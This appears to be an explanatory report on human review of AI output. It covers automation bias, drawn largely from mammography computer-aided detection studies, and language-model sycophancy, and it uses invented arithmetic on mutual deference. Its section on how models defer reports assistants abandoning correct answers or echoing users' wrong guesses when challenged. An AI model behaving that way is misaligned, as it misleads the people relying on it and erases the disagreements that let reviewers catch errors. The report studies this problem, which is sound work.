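# Human review of AI outputs when the reviewer and the model defer to each other

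## Two kinds of deference and what happens when they meet

Human review of AI output means that a person checks it for mistakes before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan that software has already analysed, or a programmer reads code that a language model wrote. Automation bias and sycophancy both make mistakes harder to catch. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that match what the user believes or wants, whether or not they are correct.

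Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of deference separately, but both can easily occur in one conversation. For example, a doctor tells the model that she suspects pneumonia, the model agrees because she said so, and she takes its agreement as confirmation. If the patient has something else, the doctor and the model end up with the same wrong answer, and there is no disagreement to alert anyone to the mistake.

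### How reviewers defer

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition of automation bias, which is that people treat a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of mistake. Suppose a model reads a contract and lists four risky clauses. A lawyer who checks those four and overlooks a fifth has made an omission error, missing a problem because the model did not flag it. A lawyer who strikes out a harmless clause because it was on the list has made a commission error, acting on wrong advice.

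Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, nine patient scenarios each in a simulated prescribing system. Every scenario included one drug that the patient should not have had. In some scenarios the software warned about the dangerous drug, in some it gave no warnings at all, and in some it missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. With no warnings, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct warnings cut that to 8%, and faulty ones raised it to 78%. Students wrongly withheld a safe drug in 7% of scenarios without warnings and in 64% when the software warned against it.

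The participants were students, and real wards do not have a serious error in every patient's list. Still, the students did worse with the faulty software than with none, even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them against a drug reference built into the system.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels for data. People corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and also when they already thought well of AI. Language models plausibly make this kind of deference worse, because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises that concern but found no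 study that had tested it directly.

### How models defer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of sycophancy in which a user asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020. GPT-4 correctly answered China. When the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure, GPT-4 apologised, cited UN food agency data and changed its answer to India. A reviewer with a baseless suspicion about the first answer would have seen it confirmed by a second answer that cited a source.

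An assistant may defer to a user's tentative guess even if the user never objects to its answer. GPT-4 correctly answered "hydrogen" when asked for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate, but when the user tentatively suggested nitrogen, it said nitrogen was correct. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants and found that a user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by as much as 27%. They attribute this partly to developers training assistants on people's ratings of answers. In the rating data they analysed, a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

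Those models were from 2023. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six somewhat newer ones, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though all six are well behind today's. Each model judged whether a hotel review was genuine or fabricated. Whatever the model answered, a follow-up message then told it that it was wrong and the opposite was true. The models switched in between 15.5% and 34% of trials, mostly from a right answer to a wrong one. The exact rates deserve some caution because they don't match the reported change in accuracy. On average, 19.4% of trials went from right to wrong and 6.1% went the other way, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a drop of 6.3.

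In echoing, a model presents a user's stated opinion as if it were the result of its own analysis. Diagnostic models sometimes do this with a doctor's first guess. A reviewer can see when a model changes its answer, but echoing is harder to spot because the reviewer has no earlier answer to compare it with.

### Why the errors have to differ

A second check helps only if it catches some of the cases the first one misses. If a person and a computer each miss one cancer in five, and they miss the same ones, using both catches no more cancers than using either alone.

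Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put this into algebra. They were reliability engineers at City University in London, and they treated a mammogram reader and a computer aid as two components of one machine. If the two search an image separately, then the probability that both miss a cancer is

P(both miss) = P(computer misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

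The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for the reader are also hard for the computer. At zero, the two fail independently, and the computer finds the same share of the cancers the reader misses as it does of all cancers. When the covariance is positive, the computer tends to miss the same cancers as the reader. An aid that is good at finding the cancers people overlook may therefore be more useful than one that is more accurate overall but finds what they would have found anyway.

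That equation assumes the reader searches without regard to the computer. Strigini and colleagues doubted this, so they built a second version around t, the reader's failure rate on cases where the computer has failed minus the rate on cases where it has succeeded. If t is 1, the reader is right exactly when the computer is right and so adds nothing. They illustrate it with made-up but realistic numbers. On easy cancers the reader fails 18% of the time after a computer failure and 14% after a success, so t is 0.04. On difficult cancers the figures are 90% and 40%, so t is 0.5. Making the computer ten times more reliable on easy cancers lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are a tenth of all the cancers, lowers it to 17.1%.

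A high t does not prove deference, as Strigini and colleagues point out. Some images may be hard for everybody. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to show readers the same cases with and without the computer's output.

Many institutions nonetheless rely on the reviewer as an independent check, and European law is about to require one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them and disregard or override their output. It names automation bias and asks that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. These duties were due to start in August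 2026, but an amendment has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for many systems, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so deals poorly with design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 also has no provision for the opposite problem, in which a system adjusts its output to agree with the overseer.

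### How breast screening works

Most research on automation bias comes from aviation and process control, as Lyell and colleagues noted in 2017. Mammography is closer to the review of AI output, because a person judges an image that software has also analysed. People have worked with such software since the late 1990s. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. A trained reader, often a radiologist, looks at the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or tell her that the screening found no problem.

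Nearly all women screened for breast cancer do not have it. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers for 2024/25, or 9 for every 1,000 women screened. If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, a reader who recalled nobody would be right 99.3% of the time. Programmes therefore judge readers by two separate figures rather than by the share of decisions they get right. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not recall.

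The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) put a single reader's sensitivity at 75% and specificity at 95%. Among 1,000 women, 7 of whom have cancer, such a reader finds about 5 of the cancers and calls back about 50 healthy women.

In the United States, one reader usually judges each mammogram. The European standard is double reading with arbitration: two readers judge each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements. The guidelines estimate that this has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%, and finds roughly one more cancer per 1,000 women than single reading. The estimate rests on three studies of old film mammograms and has wide margins (67% to 94% for sensitivity), so the improvement is more certain than its size. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*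 reports newer figures for digital images. In 99,013 screens, adding a second reader who could not see the first one's verdict raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000. The second reader found 82 extra cancers and added 530 false alarms.

Norway's breast screening programme shows the value of disagreement between reviewers. Two radiologists score every mammogram independently, and if either sees anything suspicious, the case goes to a consensus discussion. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women. The programme recalled 4.1% of them and found 3,024 cancers. In 23% of those cancers, one radiologist had scored the images as normal, and the case went to discussion because the other disagreed.

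The same data probably include errors that two human readers agreed on. Another 911 women developed cancer in the two years after screening, and in 735 of these cases (81%) both radiologists had passed the mammogram. Most of these were probably not mistakes. The NHS leaflet *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments* explains that most such cancers develop after the screening, and Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews that found visible signs on the earlier images in 20% to 25% of cases. If that rate holds for the 735, both radiologists passed mammograms with visible signs of cancer in about 150 to 180 cases. None of these cases went to a consensus discussion, because the two radiologists had agreed.

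Human readers also defer to each other when they get the chance. In Scotland, the second reader can look up the first reader's verdict before deciding. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases read by 11 people and found that second readers agreed more with colleagues more experienced than themselves. Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, but the study had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, where a cancer that both readers had cleared would show up.

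### What the computer adds, and what it cannot do

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the human reader. Here, CAD mostly means systems from before deep learning, which used pattern-recognition algorithms. (Mammography researchers call the marks "prompts", a word that now more often means instructions to a language model.) A mark is false if there is no cancer at that spot, and missing if the software left a cancer unmarked. Designers accepted many false marks to keep missing ones rare.

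The marks were meant only to draw the reader's attention. The reader still had to decide whether a marked spot was cancer and examine the rest of the image. To protect this independent judgment, the intended routine was AI-second, in which the reader examines the mammogram and forms an opinion before looking at the computer's output. In an AI-first routine, the reader sees the output before forming an opinion, which saves time but encourages the reader to skip unmarked areas. Strigini and colleagues noted that nothing in the usual set-up forced readers to keep to the AI-second order, and that they might slip into the AI-first order without noticing. Experience may not correct this habit. Cancers are rare, and cancers the computer fails to mark are rarer, so a reader sees too few to learn how far to trust the absence of a mark. For this reason, researchers in Britain had to deliberately show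 film readers such cases.

Studies of computer-aided mammography are good at measuring how far people defer to a machine, because biopsies and follow-up eventually reveal who had cancer. They cannot test whether the machine defers to the reader, because the software processes the image without the reader's input and its marks are final before the reader looks. When a language model reads the reviewer's opinion before answering, that opinion can influence its answer.

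### Both at once

Simple arithmetic shows what effect the missing half could have. The numbers below were invented for this report as an illustration and don't describe any real reviewer or model.

A reviewer and a model answer the same yes/no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other. Both are wrong on 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2), and they give the same wrong answer because there are only two possible answers. They disagree on 32% of the questions, and each is right on half of those.

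Suppose the reviewer and the model now discuss their answers. When they disagree, the model adopts the reviewer's view with probability s (sycophancy). If they still disagree, the reviewer adopts the model's view with probability a (automation bias). Both probabilities are set high here, at 0.5, which is above the rates at which Jittham's six models gave way. On the 16% of questions where only the reviewer was wrong, the model gives in half the time, which adds 8 percentage points of agreed errors. On the 16% where only the model was wrong, the model holds out half the time and the reviewer then gives in on half of those questions, which adds another 4 points. Agreed errors rise from 4% to 16%, and disagreements fall from 32% to 8%.

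The reviewer's error rate is still exactly 20%, because the reviewer picked up as many mistakes from the model as the model corrected.

With h for the reviewer's error rate and m for the model's, the general formulas are:

agreed errors = hm + h(1 − m)s + (1 − h)m(1 − s)a

remaining disagreements = [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)](1 − s)(1 − a)

The three terms in the formula for agreed errors are the questions both had wrong from the start, those where a correct model gave in to a mistaken reviewer, and those where a correct reviewer gave in to a mistaken model. Adding the remaining disagreements in which the reviewer is wrong gives the reviewer's final error rate, and most of the terms cancel:

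final error = h − (h − m)(1 − s)a

If the reviewer and the model are equally good, h − m is zero and no amount of deference changes the final error. If the model is better, deference can change it. The table gives the results for models that are wrong 20% and 10% of the time, with each party either never deferring or deferring half the time.

| Model's error rate | Who defers | Agreed errors | Remaining disagreements | Reviewer's final error |
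|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nobody | 4% | 32% | 20% |
| 20% | Reviewer only | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| 20% | Model only | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| 20% | Both | 16% | 8% | 20% |
| 10% | Nobody | 2% | 26% | 20% |
| 10% | Reviewer only | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 10% | Model only | 11% | 13% | 20% |
| 10% | Both | 13% | 6.5% | 17.5% |

With the better model, the reviewer's deference alone cuts the final error from 20% to 15%, so a reviewer who refused to defer on principle would make more mistakes. Adding the model's deference raises the error to 17.5%, because the model gives up some correct answers that the reviewer could have adopted. When the model is worse than the reviewer, its deference slightly lowers the error instead. Mammography belongs in the rows where the model never defers.

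These calculations are crude in at least two ways. They treat errors as independent, but real errors rarely are, since a case that is hard for the reviewer is often hard for the model too. This would raise the number of agreed errors even before either party defers. The formulas also assume that each party defers equally often whether it is right or wrong. A reviewer who deferred mainly when wrong would do much better than the table shows, and a model that deferred mainly when right would do worse.

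The reviewer's final accuracy doesn't reveal the main harm of deference, which is that it removes disagreements that would have flagged errors. In the top half of the table, the final error rate is 20% in every row, and in the bottom half it is lower when both parties defer than when neither does. Suppose a third person looks at every remaining disagreement and always settles it correctly, an ideal form of the arbitration used in screening. The only errors left are then those on which the reviewer and the model agree, because the third person never sees them. With the better model and no deference, these errors make up 2% of all questions, and the third person has to review 26% of questions. When both defer, the errors left make up 13%.

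## British film readers whose computer missed the cancer

The best-documented case of readers deferring to computer-aided detection (CAD) comes from a British trial of R2 Technology's ImageChecker. The trial tested whether radiographers, who normally take the X-rays, could replace a radiologist as second reader with CAD's help.

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, recruited 50 film readers from five English centres: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians. They read 180 cases twice, once with computer-aided detection (CAD) and once without, at least a week apart. Sixty of the cases were cancers. Screening had found 40 of these and missed the other 20, although a panel of radiologists later judged that the screening readers should have caught them.

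CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Taylor and colleagues also tried a set of 120 cases that favoured CAD. A reader had previously missed each of the 44 cancers in the set, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the software had marked. Again, neither sensitivity (81% with CAD, 78% without) nor specificity (87% with CAD, 86% without) differed significantly.

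Engineers at City University, who had modelled reader and computer as two parts of one machine, obtained the trial's raw data and found that readers had not ignored the computer's marks. Their paper, *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005), reports that readers missed 24.7% of cancers without CAD and 24.2% with it. They would have missed only 14.3% if they had recalled every cancer that CAD marked correctly as well as all those they had found unaided.

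They then compared each reader's two decisions about the same cancer. In 220 pairs the reader was right only with CAD, and in 202 only without it. On cancers that CAD had marked correctly, 147 decisions changed for the better and 113 for the worse. On cancers that it had missed, 73 changed for the better and 89 for the worse. Some of this is noise, since experienced readers often change their minds on a second look. In an analysis that counted each cancer once, the evidence that the accuracy of the marks made a difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

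The result was clearer for healthy women. When CAD left their images unmarked, readers wrongly recalled them in 9.7% of readings, compared with 15.5% when the same readers saw the same images without CAD. The absence of marks seems to have reassured readers, which is useful when the woman is healthy. The trial included only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few to show much about how the absence of marks affects readers when the woman has cancer.

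### A test set full of missed cancers

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive. Thirty were cancers, and CAD had missed 20 of them. It had placed no marks on 9 of those 20 and had marked only places without cancer on the other 11.

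Twenty readers from the original trial judged the new set with CAD. The researchers did not tell them that the software would do much worse this time. They tried to hide this by making the set the same size as the three sets in the trial and including only a few more cancers than the readers were used to, so that the readers would treat it like the earlier sets.

At first the researchers had no comparison group, because they only wanted to estimate how often readers fail when the computer fails. But the readers recalled just 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. Either the software's mistakes had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the researchers gave the same cases without CAD to 19 other readers of similar experience. The table shows how often each group made the correct decision, which was to recall the women with cancer and not the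 healthy ones.

| Cases | 20 readers with CAD | 19 other readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 10 cancers that CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers. It was statistically significant there and for the wrongly marked ones, but not for those that CAD had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues put specificity at 90% with CAD and 86% without, which was not a significant difference. (The rows for healthy cases imply slightly higher figures, about 93% and 88%.)

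The cancers were also hard to see, so both explanations were partly right. The researchers showed the 30 cancers again to six of the most experienced readers from the group without CAD, this time telling them where each cancer was. On the readers' advice, they excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram. Sensitivity for the remaining 24 was 61% with CAD and 73% without, still a significant difference. For cancers that CAD hadn't marked, it was 33% and 54%, but these two figures come from only five women's images because four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked.

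Some readers without CAD had recalled women whose cancers the experts could not see even with a magnifying glass. These readers may have mistaken something else for cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the sheets on which readers in the original trial had drawn what they saw. Among the less obvious cancers, about 13.5% of recalls were based on a spot that was not the cancer, both with CAD and without it.

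Many readers did not notice that the software had become worse, though the evidence is thin because only 10 of the 20 returned the questionnaire. Four of the 10 thought that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, when the proportion had roughly doubled, from about a third to two thirds. Five found the marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. Eight thought the cases were at least as easy as the earlier ones.

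The readers had also been told to examine the films before looking at the computer's marks, but the marks were on the same printed sheet where they recorded their own findings, so a reader could easily see them too early.

### Why a missing mark might matter

Alberdi and colleagues proposed two ways an unmarked image could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader might search the image less thoroughly and never see the cancer. Or the reader might see something ambiguous, notice that the computer had not marked it and decide it was harmless. In the second case, the reader is using CAD to judge what a spot is, as well as where to look.

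There is direct evidence that readers used the marks to guide their judgment. Sociologists working with Alberdi and colleagues on a 2005 paper watched readers at work and asked them to think aloud. One reader, looking at a marked area in dense breast tissue, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" but would now probably recall the woman. On other images, the sociologists saw readers treat the lack of a mark as a reason not to recall.

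The same paper reports no evidence that readers had searched less. But these methods would probably have missed a less thorough search, because a reader who thinks aloud is unlikely to mention part of the image she never looked at. Eye-tracking cameras can help detect this, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that used them with current AI.

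Readers in the trial drew each area that caught their attention and scored how suspicious it looked. Alberdi and colleagues found that when CAD had not correctly marked a cancerous area, readers using it were 4.7 percentage points less likely to record the area at all and 3.7 points less likely to score it as suspicious. This may mean that they spent less time searching, rather than noticing the same areas and giving them lower scores, though a reader who had seen an area and dismissed it might not have drawn it.

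Laboratory experiments also point to both explanations. *The message matters*, a 2024 paper on computer cues in visual search, summarises earlier findings that people miss more cancers when a cue fails than when they have no cue. Another paper, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, attributes this mainly to people searching less outside the area the cue marks. In one of its experiments, however, participants were also more likely to find a cancer and call it benign when the cue was wrong. The same laboratory has seen that effect in only some experiments.

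### How much of the gap comes from the marks

Alberdi and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. They ran the group without CAD only after seeing the surprising result, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with CAD had 12 radiologists and one breast clinician, while the group without it had six radiologists and six breast clinicians.

The table gives some reason to worry about this. Readers with CAD recalled fewer women of every kind, including those whose cancers it had marked correctly and healthy women whose images it had falsely marked. Missing marks cannot explain either of those differences. The odds of recall (recalls divided by non-recalls) were 1.7 to 2.1 times as high without CAD in four of the five kinds of case, and 3.2 times as high for unmarked cancers, or 2.4 times after removing the six probably invisible ones. Much of the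 gap could therefore come from a general difference in how readily the two groups recalled women. They may have been different sorts of reader, or using CAD may have made people less willing to recall women in general.

A study in the United States avoided the problem by having the same 19 radiologists read every mammogram with and without CAD, six months apart. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports the results, which Stephen Taplin and colleagues published in 2006. Among cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, the radiologists found 37.4% of those CAD had not marked when they read without it and 30.1% when they read with it. For cancers CAD had marked, the figures were 82.7% and 83.1%. Overall sensitivity changed little, from 63.2% without CAD to 62% with it.

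So missing marks probably do cause readers to overlook cancers, but Taplin's 7 points are a better guide to the size of the effect than the 25 points in the British follow-up. The effect was smaller still in the original British trial, where readers also served as their own comparison. Of the cancers that CAD failed to mark correctly, readers missed 57.1% when reading alone and 59.4% when using CAD, and the difference was not significant.

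Most of the overlap between the readers' failures and the computer's came from cancers that were hard for both, and less came from deference. Strigini and colleagues' t is the readers' failure rate on cases where the computer failed minus their failure rate on cases where it succeeded. In the follow-up, t works out at 0.42 for the readers with CAD and 0.33 for the readers who never saw a mark.

The mix of cases was artificial too. Half the women in the set had cancer, far more than in real screening, and the software missed two thirds of the cancers. Both groups saw the same images, so the mix alone can't explain why one did worse. But it could have made the effect of CAD larger or smaller than in a clinic, where readers also have earlier mammograms and colleagues to consult.

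### When it makes sense to trust an unmarked image

Relying on the absence of marks may be reasonable. The ImageChecker marked most mammograms somewhere, averaging about two marks per case in one evaluation, so readers routinely had to dismiss false marks. An unmarked image was unusual and probably healthy.

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) provides figures from a more realistic sample of 10,096 mammograms that two British centres had taken in 1996. A later version of the ImageChecker correctly marked 80 of the 85 cancers that screening had found at the time (8.4 per 1,000 women), and it left 36% of healthy women's images without any marks. An unmarked image therefore had at most about 1.4 chances in 1,000 of containing a cancer that the original screening had detected. In the set that Alberdi and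 colleagues built, one unmarked case in three was a cancer. Nobody had warned their readers of this, and they kept trusting unmarked images, a habit that had served them well before but did not work in this set.

Growing less suspicious when the computer leaves no mark is less safe for the cancers that human readers tend to overlook. Another 230 women in Gilbert's sample developed cancer after the 1996 screening, and the software had marked the right place on only 39 of their earlier images. Most of those cancers were probably not visible in 1996. The lack of a mark is much less reassuring for the ones that were visible and that the original readers missed. A reader who is reassured by it may be making a sensible inference, but is no longer checking the images independently of the computer.

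In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues doubted that readers could ignore missing marks even if they tried, or that they should, since the marks carry information. They suggested giving readers a rule for how much weight to put on a missing mark. They also proposed occasionally slipping invented cases with wrong computer output into the normal workload, to keep readers aware of the software's failures.

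In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers recalled 29 of the 193 cancers that had no mark in the right place. Gilbert and colleagues took this as evidence that missing marks had not misled readers, but it shows only that readers could sometimes overrule the software. The readers might have recalled more of these cancers without computer-aided detection, but the study can't test this because the same people did not also read the images unaided. The procedure may also have helped, because readers had to write down what they saw before opening the marks.

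Gilbert and colleagues also looked at the size of the marks, which this version of the software made larger for areas it rated as more suspicious. Among cancers with a correctly placed mark for a mass, or lump, readers recalled 94% of those with large marks and 71% of those with small ones. Among healthy women with mass marks, they recalled 10% of those with large marks and 5% of those with small ones. The larger marks may have influenced readers, but people often find the same areas suspicious as the software does, so readers might have made the same decisions if every mark had been the same size.

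### How an average of zero can hide harm

The City University group also suspected that CAD had helped some readers in the original trial and hindered others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, set out to separate them. They needed to know how hard each cancer was and how good each reader was, and took both from the readings without CAD:

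difficulty of a cancer (d) = share of readers who missed it

ability of a reader (s) = sensitivity + specificity − 1

On the ability scale, 0 means recalling women at random and 1 means never making a mistake. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The cancers varied even more in how hard they were to detect. All 50 readers recalled 18 of the 60 without help, while a few cancers were missed by nearly everyone.

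Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two statistical models, one to the decisions with CAD and one to those without. Each model estimated the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The effect of CAD was the difference between them:

impact(d, s) = P(recall with CAD) − P(recall without CAD)

When they plotted the result, CAD seemed to help average readers with easier cancers and hinder the best readers with harder ones. They used the plot to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then checked the actual decisions. The 44 less discriminating readers recalled the 45 easier cancers slightly more often with CAD, by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The 6 most discriminating readers recalled the 15 difficult cancers less often with CAD, by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD,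 those six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. With CAD they recalled only about 26%, so they lost their advantage on these cancers.

The large loss nearly disappears in the average because it affects so few decisions. Forty-four readers judging 45 cancers made 1,980 decisions, so a gain of 1.6 percentage points added about 32 correct recalls. Six readers judging 15 cancers made only 90 decisions, so a loss of 14.5 points removed about 13. The net gain was about 19 correct recalls out of 3,000 decisions, or 0.6 of a percentage point. The trial's overall net gain was 18 (220 decisions were better with CAD and 202 were worse), so gains and losses in the remaining 930 decisions must have roughly cancelled out.

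Povyakalo and colleagues make clear that all this was exploratory. They chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effect appeared, so the confidence intervals are less reassuring than they look. Six readers is also a very small group. Taylor and colleagues had already tested whether CAD affected able and less able readers differently, and found no evidence that it did.

Regression to the mean could also explain part of the result. The six best performers on one set of readings will include some who were lucky, and they will tend to do worse on another set with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08 with only 50 readers, which is weak grounds for ruling it out.

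The 2008 analysis of readers' drawings dealt with this better because Alberdi and colleagues measured ability and difficulty using readings both with and without CAD, instead of only those without. They still found that the best 10% to 20% of readers did worse with CAD on cancerous areas of moderate difficulty. This was a more careful analysis of data from the same trial, not a replication.

The 2008 analysis also makes it harder to attribute the best readers' losses to missing marks, because it looked at areas that CAD had marked correctly. Missing marks would otherwise be a natural explanation, since CAD had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may have distracted good readers. Or, after so many false marks, these readers may have come to treat a mark on a borderline spot as a reason to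 be less suspicious of it.

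## Computer marks compared with a second human reader in routine screening

Cancer is far rarer in routine screening than in the British test sets, so each computer mark is much less informative. The largest studies of CAD in routine screening come from the United States, where it became a normal part of screening within about ten years.

### How CAD spread in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. The early studies that supported it had mostly measured how often the software marked cancers in selected sets of mammograms, not whether radiologists in ordinary clinics found more cancers with it.

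*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

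### Why nearly every mark is false

At the ImageChecker's average of about two marks per case, a figure from Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, 1,000 women's mammograms carry about 2,000 marks. Suppose that five of the women have a cancer and that the software marks all five:

share of marks that point to a cancer = 5 ÷ 2,000 = 1 in 400

The odds that a mark is right are closer to 1 in 200 if the software marks each cancer on both of the usual X-ray views. Either way, nearly all the marks are false because 995 of the 1,000 women are healthy. In the original British trial, CAD correctly marked about 40 of the 60 cancers among 180 cases. At two marks per case, about one mark in nine would have been right, so readers in the trial had much better reason to take a mark seriously than clinic readers do.

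Even the marks that point to a cancer usually don't help, because the radiologist would have found that cancer anyway. Lehman and colleagues calculated that under the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, a 20% improvement in sensitivity, a radiologist would find about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women and have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Someone who read 5,000 mammograms a year would see at least 10,000 marks, of which about five would reveal a cancer she would otherwise have missed. She would quickly get used to dismissing marks, and five cases a year would give her little chance to learn which ones to take seriously.

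She would also need to dismiss false marks extremely consistently. If she recalled a healthy woman because of one false mark in every 100, that would add 20 false alarms per 1,000 women. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms that screening had passed as normal, including 31 from women who later developed cancer. With CAD, they recalled 42.1% of the women with cancer, up from 32.2%, and 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. If both changes carried over to 1,000 screened women, five of whom had cancer, CAD would find about 0.5 more cancers and add about 70 false alarms.

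### What happened in American clinics

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a large study of routine use, based on records from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities started using the ImageChecker during that time. At those seven, recall rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of mammograms, and biopsies rose by a fifth. At two marks per mammogram, the increase in recall is what would happen if radiologists acted on about one false mark in 65. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity appeared to rise, but only 156 of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

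The kind of cancer they found may have changed. Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still inside the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers, a barely statistically significant difference. CAD is good at marking specks of calcium, a common sign of this condition. Ductal carcinoma in situ usually progresses more slowly than invasive cancer, so finding more of it may save few lives.

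Fenton's group then studied 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states; 25 of the facilities had adopted CAD. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that CAD did not significantly change the odds of finding a cancer, or of finding it at an earlier stage or a smaller size. False alarms increased much less than in the earlier study. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, recall rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at the facilities that adopted CAD. The two studies are not fully independent, because the second included the same three states and years as the first.

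The 2007 study found no sign that the effect of CAD changed with time, as it might have if radiologists had recalled fewer healthy women once they got used to the marks. Leaving out each facility's first three months with the software made little difference.

Both of Fenton's studies used film mammograms. Lehman and colleagues examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists who read them used CAD for about four fifths and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without it. Excluding each radiologist's first year of using CAD did not change the results. The table compares these figures with those from the earlier studies.

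| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 7 facilities before and after CAD, 1998–2002 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Film, 25 facilities before and after CAD, 1998–2006 | no change | no change | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Digital, all 271 radiologists, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Digital, the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

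### Whether deference explains the missed cancers

The last row of the table is the most worrying because it covers 107 radiologists who worked at some sites with CAD and at others without it, so differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain the gap. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Lehman and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that readers overlook more cancers when CAD fails to mark them, but they say that a subgroup result like this needs caution.

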